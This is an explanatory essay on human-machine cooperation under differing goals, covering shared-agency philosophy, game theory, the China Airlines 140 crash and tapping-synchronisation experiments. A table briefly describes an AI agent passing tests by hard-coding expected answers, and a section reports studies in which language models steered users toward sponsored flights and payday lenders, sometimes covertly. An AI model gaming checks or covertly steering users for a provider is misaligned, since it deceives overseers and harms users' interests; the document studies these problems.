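# Human-computer teamwork when the goals differ: feedback, synchronisation and the measurement of intention

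## What it takes for a person and a machine to work together

Human-machine cooperation is a field of research and engineering about people and automated systems acting on the same thing at the same time. A driver and a steering assistant turn the wheels of the same car, a pilot and an autopilot control the same aircraft, and a programmer and an AI agent work on the same code. An AI agent is a machine that runs on a language model and carries out many steps on a person's behalf, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) lists nine names for such partnerships, from "man-machine symbiosis" to "human-AI teaming", drawn from human-computer interaction, robotics, AI and engineering. "Machine" can refer to the automated partner in all of them.

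A person and a machine that work together often have different goals. A driver who swings wide to give a cyclist room works against an assistant that keeps the car in the middle of the lane, even though the driver is being sensible and the assistant is not faulty. Cooperation in such cases therefore takes more than a well-built machine.

Joint activity is work in which what each party does depends on what the other does, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs. A goal is the outcome a party acts to bring about. For a machine, the word means only the objective or target that its controller acts to achieve, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, and does not imply that the machine has an inner life.

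An intention is a goal or plan that a person has settled on and is acting on, as distinct from a wish or a passing thought. The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022). The traveller looks for a plane ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris for the same days, but leaves the journey from the airport for later. Intentions are therefore stable enough to predict from, but they are also partial, so a machine that tries to work out what a person intends will sometimes look for a detail that the person has not yet decided.

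### One situation, two inputs

A person and any machine they work with share one situation, which both can change. Each has its own input and its own objective, and each sends signals to the other.

| | Driver and steering assistant | Pilot and autopilot | Programmer and AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared situation | The car's place on the road | The aircraft's height, speed and heading | The code |
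| Person's input | Force on the steering wheel | Control movements and settings | Edits and instructions |
| Machine's input | Force from a steering motor | Movements of the control surfaces | Edits and commands |
| Person's objective | Room for a cyclist | A lower altitude in time to land | A program that colleagues can maintain |
| Machine's objective | The middle of the lane | The last altitude selected | Tests that pass |
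| Signals to the person | The push of the wheel | Displays and the feel of the aircraft | Messages and changed files |
| Signals to the machine | Readings from a force sensor | Control movements and settings | Instructions, corrections and edits |

These parts form a feedback loop, in which each party's action changes what the other perceives and so what the other does next. When the driver pulls left, for example, the assistant's sensors register the pull and the car's drift, and its motor pushes back. The driver feels the push and grips harder. The loop will not necessarily settle into a useful state.

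The loop also distinguishes a partner from a tool. A tool such as a hammer only needs directing, but a partner acts on its own reading of the situation, so one must also predict what it will do. A robot that cleans an empty house is neither, because nobody is there to steer it or coordinate with it. In their work on a method they call Coactive Design, Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and other colleagues want robots to move away from the older patterns of remote-controlled tool and independent automaton, and towards the interdependent teammate. Researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC, 2017) define interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage "required or opportunistic dependencies" in joint activity. A dependency is required when neither party can finish alone, and opportunistic when either could but help would improve the result.

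### Bratman's three marks

Agents can depend on each other without cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from the philosopher John Searle. When rain starts in a park, scattered people run to the same shelter. On another day, a dance company performs exactly the same movements in the same park. Only the dancers are acting together, and for Searle the difference lies in what each person intends.

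In *Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman (1999) considers the simplest version of the problem, in which two people sing a duet or paint a house together and neither has authority over the other. He identifies three defining features of such activity, which Cila illustrates with two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room.

The first mark is commitment to the joint activity. Each flatmate intends that they clean the room together, and each will make a new plan if something goes wrong. Their reasons can differ. John wants a clean home, while Bob hopes to find a lost earphone.

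The second requirement is mutual responsiveness, which means that each partner responds to what the other is actually doing. For example, Bob fills the mop bucket when he sees that John has nearly finished vacuuming. If they had only agreed that John would vacuum before work and Bob would mop in the evening, each would have fitted his plan to the other's and then worked alone. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation", and it does not meet the requirement.

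The third mark is commitment to mutual support. Bob will lift the sofa so that John can clean under it, at least if the burden is bearable. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, points out that Bratman requires only a willingness to help in some relevant circumstance.

Bratman requires that the parties intend their sub-plans (the smaller plans through which each means to carry out the shared one) to mesh. Suppose John and Bob both intend to clean the room, but John will use only ecological cleaning products and Bob only the cheap ones under the sink. Their sub-plans cannot both succeed. The requirement also excludes some kinds of deception. If Bob secretly adds the cheap product to John's bucket, they are no longer cooperating, even though the cleaning continues.

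Bratman's 2022 restatement turns the account into five conditions for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

- Each intends that they travel together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which excludes throwing the other into the boot of the car.
- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they adjust to one another on the way.
- Each will persist, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
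- All of this is largely open to both.

The fourth condition addresses a worry, which Hoffman shares, about how anyone can intend somebody else's action. Bratman replies that if I can be confident you will go on as long as I do, my intention helps settle what we both do.

He claims that the five together are enough for acting together, and leaves open whether anything else would also be enough. He also says that the travellers may have different reasons for the trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sharper case, in which representatives of rival parties pass a law together although each side's motives are unacceptable to the other. However, a person who joins in only to gain control over the other may spoil the sharing. Still, this is encouraging for a person and a machine with different objectives, because they need not agree on final ends to work together. Their plans for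 carrying out the shared activity do have to fit together, and a steering assistant that blocks the swing around the cyclist fails to meet that condition.

### The Basic Compact

Bratman was describing people. In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich, who study how people work with technology, published an account that engineers could use for machines. It centres on what they call the Basic Compact, an agreement, often unspoken, to work together and prevent coordination from breaking down. Parties to it relax some of their own short-term goals so that longer-term ones can succeed. The group's companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), describes this as a commitment to "some degree of aligning multiple goals".

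"Some degree" matters because the long-term goals may be common to everyone, as in a relay team, or individual. Drivers on a motorway each want their own safe journey, and they give way to one another to get it. Bratman would probably not count them as acting together, because he says that strangers who avoid one another on a crowded pavement, however deftly, are not yet walking together. The Compact therefore covers looser arrangements than his account does, and a person and a machine with different objectives look more like these drivers than like duet partners.

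The parties must keep renewing the Compact. In conversation, people do this by taking turns, showing interest and repairing misunderstandings in their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each holds and relies on the other to hold. This takes time and energy, because each party has to send signals and watch the other. A party that means to drop out must also say so. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break the rules of the road, and can use the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. An assistant that switches itself off without a clear warning breaks this part of the Compact.

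The five researchers draw ten challenges from this account for a machine to be a "team player". It must enter into the Compact; model the other parties' intentions and actions; be predictable; be directable; make its own status and intentions obvious; interpret others' signals; negotiate goals; keep its plans open to revision by its partners; help manage attention; and help limit the effort of coordination.

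Three requirements do most of the practical work, and the Coactive Design researchers name them together: observability, predictability and directability.

A party is observable when its partner can see its present state, its target and what it is about to do. Klein's group give the example of ice on an aircraft's wing making the lift uneven while the automation compensates without any sign to the crew. When the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over late and unprepared. Simple alarms help less than one would expect, because an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late.

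Predictability means that a party does not act erratically and can anticipate its partner. People quickly hand tasks to simple mechanisms that always respond in the same way, but hesitate to hand them to complex ones. Adapting to its operator may make a machine harder to predict, and the operator may then stop adapting to it.

A party is directable when its partner can deliberately change what it does as conditions and priorities change. One way to make software directable is to use a policy, a limit on the machine's behaviour that people can alter while it is running, without rewriting its code. Directability is of little use without observability, because a pilot, for example, can't correct a problem without noticing it.

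All three requirements also apply to the person, but they are harder to meet in that case. An engineer can add a display that shows an autopilot's target altitude, but the machine has to infer the pilot's target from behaviour or ask for it.

### Whether a machine can share a goal

Klein's group doubted that machines could fully meet the first of their challenges. They wrote that no automation available in 2004 or on the horizon could enter into the Compact as people do. At best, a machine might take part as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and anticipating poorly. The point about language is dated now that people can hold a conversation with an AI system, but the doubt about whether a machine can commit to the Compact is harder to dismiss.

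Other researchers include a shared goal in their definitions of teamwork. Grosz and Kraus (1996), computer scientists working on teams of people and computers, describe collaboration as participants working jointly to perform a task or "satisfy a shared goal". Recent definitions of human-AI teaming also include a common goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) ask whether that goal is the immediate task or the purpose of the whole team, and how anyone would tell a machine that shares it from a mere tool.

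Hughes and Habli examined what researchers have been calling a team, but did not settle the question. They collected 53 experimental papers from before April 2025, containing 54 studies, and sorted the studies by how team members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one person and one AI system worked in sequence. In one of these, the system suggested a label for a picture and the person made the final choice. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in this group is more than a tool. Seven other studies gave people and machines interchangeable roles, such as scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League*, although the usual definition of a team calls for unique and complementary abilities. A strict reading would exclude both groups, which make up 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 per cent.

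That figure comes from a search that covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and only one author did the coding. The 25 studies also fail for two different reasons, and only the 18 bear on whether the machine was a partner. None of this measures whether any machine shared a goal. In most of these studies, the task set the goal, such as winning the game, classifying the objects or rescuing the victims.

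Hughes and Habli looked for negotiation, in which parties in conflict try to resolve their differences, and found none in the studies they reviewed. None of those studies had people and AI systems deliberately hold opposing views, so they provide very little evidence about partners whose goals differ.

The dispute is about what it means to share a goal. In a weak sense, a machine shares a person's goal when its objective picks out the same outcome, so an autopilot set to 10,000 feet shares the goal of a pilot who wants to be at 10,000 feet. Bratman's conditions are much more demanding, since they involve intentions about the other party's intentions. But he also allows that different psychological mechanisms might play the same role in acting together. He is writing about people, so applying this to machines is a further step. If one takes it, the machine is judged by its behaviour: whether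 it keeps its plan compatible with the person's, responds to changes, and helps when the person is in trouble. A machine could meet these criteria in one kind of task but not in another.

If machines cannot share goals in the thick sense, their objectives can only match a person's. A steering assistant's objective may match the driver's for an hour and then diverge when they meet a cyclist, and nothing in that objective gives the assistant a reason to help with the new manoeuvre. In Bratman's account, the intention itself provides that reason, because anyone who intends that *we* arrive has a reason to carry the other's luggage. With a machine, either a designer has to foresee the need and build in the help, or the person has to notice what is missing and do it themselves. Similarly, a machine that cannot agree to the Basic Compact can still follow a rule about when to yield, but people have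 to write the rule and answer for it. Hughes and Habli have this in mind when they argue that safety analysis, regulation and decisions about moral and legal responsibility need clearer definitions.

A machine needs to be observable, predictable and directable whether or not it shares any goals or intentions with the person working with it. A driver, for example, has to know what a driving assistant is about to do and be able to stop it.

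## How the person's goal and the machine's goal come apart

When a driver pulls out to clear a cyclist and the steering assistant steers back, the two may still have the same goal, because different kinds of disagreement can produce the same push on the wheel.

Suppose the assistant is programmed to move the car over for cyclists, but its camera has missed one. The driver and the assistant then differ only in the information they have. A better camera would end the conflict, and so would using the indicator, if the designers have programmed the assistant to stop resisting when the driver signals.

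In another car, the camera has detected the cyclist, and the assistant and the driver have the same objective of getting past without a collision. The assistant's plan is to brake and wait for a wider stretch of road, while the driver means to pass now. This is a disagreement about means, and more facts about the cyclist may not settle it. Either plan would work if both followed it.

In another car, the assistant's only objective is to keep to the middle of the lane. It will steer back there even when the camera has a clear view of the cyclist, because its controller doesn't include the distance to the cyclist in its calculations. The driver and the assistant have different goals here, so somebody has to change the assistant's objective or let the driver overrule it.

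A rough test of what a conflict is about is to imagine that the person and the machine have the same facts. If the conflict disappears, it was about information. If it persists, but either plan would meet both parties' goals, it is about means. An engineer can run this test with the car's logs, but a driver can't run it at the wheel, where all these conflicts feel the same.

### Where the divergence comes from

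The table gives seven causes, each with a case. Most of the cases are simple illustrations.

| Cause | Case | What would end the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The machine inferred the wrong goal | A person reaches for a jar, and a robot arm moves to fetch the cup beside it | Better evidence of what the person intends |
| The person changed their mind | A driver on the way to work decides to collect a sick child, and the navigation system keeps routing back to the office | A quick way to enter the new goal |
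| The machine pursues a measurable stand-in | An AI agent makes a program's tests pass by writing the expected answers into the code | A better measure, or a person who reviews the work |
| A mode is on that the person does not know about or understand | An autopilot climbs away while the crew tries to land | A clear display and an easy way out of the mode |
| The machine also serves an employer or vendor | A travel assistant recommends the flight that earns its operator a commission | A change in what the operator gains, or an outside check |
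| The machine serves several users | An office thermostat receives one request for 19 degrees and another for 23 | A rule for weighing the requests |
| The machine has data about a constraint that the person cannot see | A car will not accelerate because its radar has detected a stopped vehicle beyond the lorry in front | An explanation to the driver |

When a machine's goal differs from the person's, the machine may have inferred the wrong goal or the person may have changed their mind. The two cases can look identical, but they require different designs. A machine that collects evidence over a whole journey will become more accurate about a fixed goal but slower to notice a new one.

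Stand-ins for a goal are misleading because they work at first. As long as writing a working program is the easiest way to pass a test, an agent that tries to pass the test also does what the programmer wants. When the agent finds an easier way, it can pass the test without writing a working program.

When a machine has several users, the conflict is between the users, and the machine cannot satisfy one without disappointing another. Users who expect it to average their requests may also exaggerate them.

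The hidden constraint is a problem for the view that the person's goal should always take priority. If the driver forces the car past the lorry, the car does what the driver wanted but hits the stopped vehicle.

### Three classes of game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It helps to sort these conflicts by how closely the parties' interests agree. The tables below use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff, a score for how well the outcome serves their goal. The second is the machine's score under its own objective, except in the last table, where it is the gain to the seller who runs the machine.

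The driver's and the assistant's interests coincide when both score well for passing the cyclist together or waiting together, and both score badly for steering against each other.

| | Assistant steers out | Assistant holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pulls out | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Driver holds back | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A person and a machine with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. If each chose at random, they would clash half the time and average 1 point. A clear signal or a fixed convention raises the average to 2, and neither gains by misleading the other. Assistance games, in which the person and the machine share one payoff that only the person knows, are games of this kind.

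Interests partly conflict when the assistant's objective also rewards staying in the lane, while the driver is in a hurry.

| | Assistant steers out | Assistant holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pulls out | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver holds back | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The driver and the assistant both still lose from a clash, but they prefer different ways of avoiding one, so clear signals are no longer enough. If neither will always give way, there is a stable pattern in which the driver pulls out two times in three and the assistant holds back two times in three. It is stable because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The assistant, for example, averages the same from steering out (2/3 × 1) as from holding back (1/3 × 2). In this pattern they clash in five encounters out of nine, and each averages two thirds of a point, less than the 1 point either would get by always giving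 way.

An arbitration rule, which decides whose input counts when the two conflict, helps here. Even the party it goes against does better than in the stalemate. The designer also has more power in this game than the table suggests. If the assistant is built never to yield, the driver does best by giving in, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

Interests are opposed when one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a seller's booking assistant hides a $10 markup in either the fare or the baggage fee, and the customer has time to check only one.

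| | Markup in the fare | Markup in the baggage fee |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks the fare | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Customer checks the baggage fee | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

A customer who checks at random loses $5 on average, wherever the markup is, but she loses $10 if she tells the assistant beforehand what she will check. A good partner needs to be observable and predictable, but here that costs her money. She needs outside protection, such as a price-comparison site, a law against hidden fees or an assistant that someone else runs.

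People probably rarely have goals completely opposed to those of the machines they choose to use, since even a greedy seller wants the customer to come back. How the goals relate matters because a remedy that works in one case can do harm in another. Sharing more information with the machine helps when its goals match the person's, but leaves the person vulnerable when the goals are opposed. A person who guards against a well-aligned machine, however, loses its help.

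### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed while approaching Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the flight from its recorders in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). About 100 seconds passed between the first mistake and the crash, and for about 30 of them the crew and the autopilots were steering towards different outcomes.

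The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits below the thrust lever knobs and moves in the same direction as the thrust levers when a pilot reduces power. In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away to try again. The engines added thrust, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to disengage "it", most likely meaning the go-around mode.

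Thirteen seconds after the slip, somebody switched on both autopilots. The Commission could not determine who, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. The go-around mode was still on, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too, and their target was a climb when the crew wanted to land.

The first officer and the autopilots then moved different parts of the tail. The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the back, tilts as a whole, and the elevators are flaps hinged to its rear edge. By pushing the control wheel forward, the first officer overpowered the autopilots' commands to the elevators and held the elevators nose-down. His push did not stop the stabiliser, which the autopilots tilted nose-up to resume the climb. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. It has much more effect per degree than the elevators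 because its surface is about three times as large.

For a while the two inputs cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then, as the first officer reduced thrust, began to descend, which was what the crew wanted. The captain was probably looking out at the runway, and the flight path gave him little sign that the two inputs were opposing each other at the tail.

The crew could see that they were in go-around mode, and the captain twice told the first officer so, but they apparently did not understand how to leave it. Pressing the button for landing mode had no effect because the pilot first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways control, a requirement the manual explained badly.

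The stabiliser was much harder to notice. Indicators and turning trim wheels on the central console showed its movement, but they were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally included a sound that warned of stabiliser movement in both automatic and manual flight. After the British aviation authority asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the warning during automatic landings, Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. The first officer could feel that the wheel was unusually heavy, but he did not tell the captain. He switched off the autopilots after half a minute and only then reported, "I still cannot push it down".

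Switching off the autopilots ended the conflict of goals but did not move the stabiliser. A few seconds later, an automatic stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He then probably decided to go around after all, which had been the autopilots' goal. But the stabiliser was still far out of position, and the extra thrust helped to raise the nose to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled and fell.

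Airbus and the pilots both wanted a safe flight, and neither wanted an autopilot that climbed against its crew. The failures were in information and in arbitration between the pilots' commands and the autopilot's. In most other modes, pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force would have disconnected the autopilot. In June 1993, after three serious incidents in which pilots and automation had worked against each other, Airbus offered a modification that extended this to go-arounds above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to make it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident.

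The Commission considered that the modification would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser position. It would have worked even for a crew that did not understand the conflict, because they were already pushing on the controls. But below 400 feet, an autopilot in go-around mode could still move the stabiliser against the pilot. The Commission also listed twelve factors in the accident, including poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over, so better automation would have solved only part of the problem.

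### When the provider gains from bad advice

The provider of a commercial AI assistant may profit from advice that costs the user money, whereas Airbus gained nothing from the autopilots' climb. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle this conflict between provider and user in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, and Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiments on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two were from OpenAI.

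In the main test, the model acts as a booking assistant for a travel site. The site's operator gives it instructions, hidden from the user, that mention a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The user asks for help getting to Mumbai, and the model can recommend either of two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or another at $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The two OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent.

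In a harsher test, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, to a user in financial distress. The open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, which does not distinguish recommendations from warnings, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the result by less than 2 per cent.

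These rates may not hold for the strongest current systems, because the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old and several of the others are small. Wu and colleagues did test some newer models. Ryan Liu told Yashee, in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI companies?*, that in one setting Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored product to 74 per cent of high-income users and 27 per cent of low-income users.

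Users can guard against the expensive flight simply by asking for a neutral comparison table first. Maier and colleagues found that sponsored recommendations then fell to 1 per cent in the open-weight models and to zero in the OpenAI ones. This only works if the user suspects a problem and has something to compare. Maier and colleagues do not expect price comparison to protect someone whom the assistant sends to a payday lender.

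These experiments measured what models recommend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what people do with such advice. They randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose one book to keep. They measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

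| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

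The large effect came from persuasion in the conversation, and position in the list made little difference. The labels lowered this effect by 5.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Hiding the intent roughly halved the sponsor's gain over the search engine but made the steering much harder to spot.

It is less clear that the readers were worse off. Books were sponsored at random, so a sponsored book was no worse on average than any other. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and those who had faced persuasion did so about as often as the rest. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 points. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) argues that choosing a sponsored product does not by itself show a loss to the user. The book experiment therefore looks like a partial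 conflict, in which the sponsor cares a great deal which book people take and many readers do not. The flight to Mumbai is different, because a user who follows the advice pays about twice as much for a similar trip.

Neither experiment describes how ChatGPT's advertising currently works. *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, displays them separately from the answers and says they do not influence the answers. Wu and colleagues accept that the subtler distortions they tested, such as hiding a price, cannot arise in that format. The advertising business is growing quickly, though. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to 31 European markets in August.

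Labelling an advertisement may not stop it from influencing a machine's advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent.

One proposed remedy is to give conversational agents a fiduciary duty, an obligation like a trustee's to act in the client's best interest. In the version that *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes, an agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to advise. The book experiment suggests that disclosure is the weakest of these options, since a label leaves the sponsor's incentive and the persuasion in place. Eliminating the commission would change what the provider stands to gain.

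## Feedback and staying in step

A driver and a steering assistant can swing a car from side to side even when they share the goal of keeping it in the middle of the lane and have the same view of the road, because each corrects the error without allowing for the other's correction.

A driver and an assistant both correct a car's distance from the middle of the lane, the gap g, in short time steps. On each step, each of them removes a fraction k of the gap. Together they remove 2k of it, so the next gap is (1 − 2k)g. At k = 0.5 each removes half the gap, and it closes in one step. At k = 1 each removes the whole gap, so a car that starts 80 centimetres too far left ends up 80 centimetres too far right, and keeps swinging between the two. Between 0.5 and 1 the car overshoots by less each time and settles in the middle, while above 1 each swing is wider than the last.

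At k = 1, either party alone would centre the car in a single step, but together they never close the gap. The gap closes fastest when the fractions that the two parties remove add up to 1, and never closes when they add up to 2 or more. A driver who already removes 0.8 of the gap needs an assistant that removes only about 0.2. An engineer who tunes an assistant with nobody at the wheel can therefore end up with one that makes a good driver worse.

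Real drivers and assistants also act on slightly old information, because eyes, muscles, sensors and motors all take time. If both see the gap one step late, the next gap is the present gap minus 2k times the previous one. The table shows the successive positions of a car after a gust of wind has pushed it 80 centimetres to the left. Negative numbers are positions to the right of the middle.

| Fraction each removes | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
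|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −80 | −80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| k = 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| k = 0.125 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

At k = 0.5, which was ideal without the delay, the car now swings for ever. At step 2 it is exactly where both parties want it, but both are still responding to the 80 centimetres they saw at step 1, so they push it out on the other side. The swings die away at k = 0.25, and the car never crosses the middle at k = 0.125. Each party therefore has to correct more gently when the information arrives later.

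Different goals also keep the two parties working against each other. Suppose there is no delay and each party removes a quarter of its own error per step, but the driver now wants to be 80 centimetres out to pass a cyclist while the assistant still steers for the middle. The car settles 40 centimetres out, and neither party reaches its target because each keeps undoing the other's correction. If the driver corrects harder, the car settles further out. If the assistant then corrects equally hard, the car moves back to halfway, but the pair is closer to swinging than before. The opposing inputs at Nagoya cancelled out for a while in a similar way.

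### Keeping time with a partner that adapts

Psychologists can measure corrections of this kind by asking people to tap a finger in time with a series of tones. The gap is the time between a tap and its tone. In *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, Van der Steen and Keller (2013) review this work and put the usual human correction at 0.2 to 0.8 of the gap. People shift their next tap automatically, often without noticing that they were early or late. They can also change the tempo they are keeping, but that takes attention, and they have to notice that the tempo of the tones has changed.

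With an ordinary metronome, only the person corrects the gap. Repp and Keller replaced the metronome with a virtual partner, a computer that also shifted its tones by a set fraction of the gap. By the arithmetic above, if the person corrects 50% of the gap and the partner corrects 30%, 20% remains after one beat. If the partner corrects 90%, the pair overshoots by 40%. A brain-imaging study that van der Steen and Keller describe fits this, at least loosely. People found it easier to keep time with a partner that adapted moderately than with one that adapted too much, and keeping time with the over-adaptive partner drew more on brain areas associated with deliberate control.

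People working together may avoid some of this double correction. When pairs of musicians took turns tapping to a pacing signal, each tended to copy the other's small deviations instead of cancelling them. In another experiment, two people who could hear only each other's taps kept time as well as each did with a metronome, which was more regular than a human partner but did not respond to them.

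People cope with delay mainly by predicting what comes next. Musicians in an ensemble typically play notes that should coincide within 30 to 50 milliseconds of each other. The fastest human reactions to a sound take about 100 milliseconds, so the musicians can't be waiting to hear a note before they respond. People differ in how far they predict a change of tempo or follow it a beat late, and this partly explains how well two people keep time together. Predictability is therefore useful in a machine, because its partner can start to act before seeing what it does.

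### A virtual hand with the opposite target

In these tapping experiments, both parties were trying to make the taps and tones coincide. In *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009) built a virtual partner that worked against the task. They asked ten people to move their right index finger in phase with a hand on a screen, so that both fingers bent together and stretched together. But the equations that moved the virtual hand made it more stable in anti-phase, where one finger bends while the other stretches.

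Those equations come from the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which its authors published in 1985 to describe how a person's two hands keep time. It also fits two people who can see each other move. The model tracks the relative phase, φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle: 0 when they are in phase and π, half a cycle, when they are in anti-phase. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, write the model as a landscape whose valleys are the stable patterns. Leaving out random noise, the slope of that landscape gives the rate at which the relative phase changes:

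dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both a and b are positive numbers. A small departure from the in-phase pattern shrinks at a rate of 4b + a, and a small departure from anti-phase at a rate of 4b − a. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, the rates are 5 and 3, so both patterns are stable, but in-phase is more stable. As the fingers move faster, b falls relative to a. When b/a reaches 0.25, the rate for anti-phase is zero and nothing pulls the fingers back to it. This matches the observation that someone who wiggles both index fingers in anti-phase and gradually speeds up will usually slip into phase without meaning to.

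Kelso and colleagues made the virtual hand oppose the person by reversing the coupling, the part of the equations through which the person's movement affects the hand. The computer multiplied the finger's measured movement by a number, μ, before using it. When μ was negative, the computer treated a bend as a stretch, so the hand tended towards anti-phase. When the researchers simulated a whole system with reversed coupling, it settled at a phase difference of about a quarter of a cycle, halfway between in-phase and anti-phase.

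The researchers first found the speed at which each person lost the anti-phase pattern, then chose a slow and a fast rate below it, so that either the person's target or the computer's could be achieved. Each person then did 32 trials of 100 seconds. In half of them, the person could see the hand and the hand responded to the person. In a quarter, the hand moved regularly whatever the person did. In the rest, the hand responded but the screen was off, so the person couldn't see it.

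Kelso and colleagues called a trial stable if the person held one steady phase relation for at least 90 per cent of it, switching if the pair repeatedly lost and regained the in-phase pattern, and unstable if the phase drifted most of the time.

| | Slow, hand responded and opposed | Slow, hand ignored the person | Fast, hand responded and opposed | Fast, hand ignored the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
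| Stable | 42.5% | 75% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Switching | 37.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| Unstable | 20% | 12.5% | 65% | 55% |

At the slow rate, a hand with the opposite target cut the share of stable trials from three quarters to well under half. Most of the lost stable trials became switching trials, in which the pair spent some time in each party's preferred pattern. At the fast rate the contrast was much weaker, because people could hardly ever stay with the hand even when it did not respond to them, so there was little stability for a conflict to reduce.

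The on-screen hand could not establish an anti-phase pattern by itself. With the screen off, 97.5 per cent of trials were unstable at both rates. When people could see the hand, they sometimes moved into anti-phase with it, although they were trying not to and people normally slip out of anti-phase rather than into it. The anti-phase episodes therefore came from the two-way interaction between the person and the hand.

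The task also became harder when a person succeeded in staying in phase, because the reversed coupling gradually shrank the hand's movement until the person could barely see what to follow. People found several ways round this. Some let the pair slip briefly into anti-phase, which restored the hand's movement, and then returned to moving in phase. Some made smaller movements themselves, and some shifted the centre of their movement towards a bent finger. Kelso and colleagues tested the last two tactics in simulation, with a computed wave in place of the person, and found that either could keep the hand moving for the whole trial. Nobody had suggested these tactics, and the researchers saw no sign that people planned them. Some participants said afterwards that the machine was "messing" with them.

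The brief switch is probably the most interesting of these tactics for work with a machine that has a different goal. By giving way for a moment, the person spent more of the trial doing what they wanted. But the experiment had no condition in which a responsive hand favoured the same pattern as the person. The slow-rate difference might therefore be partly due to the hand's responsiveness, not only its opposition.

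Dumas, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network Linking Real-Time Social Coordination*, compared shared and conflicting goals using a virtual hand that always responded. Twenty people each did 80 short trials. The hand favoured either the pattern the person was aiming for or the opposite one, and on some trials it switched halfway through. Coordination was less steady when the hand opposed the person, and least steady after a switch. Because the hand always responded, the first result shows that conflict itself makes coordination less steady.

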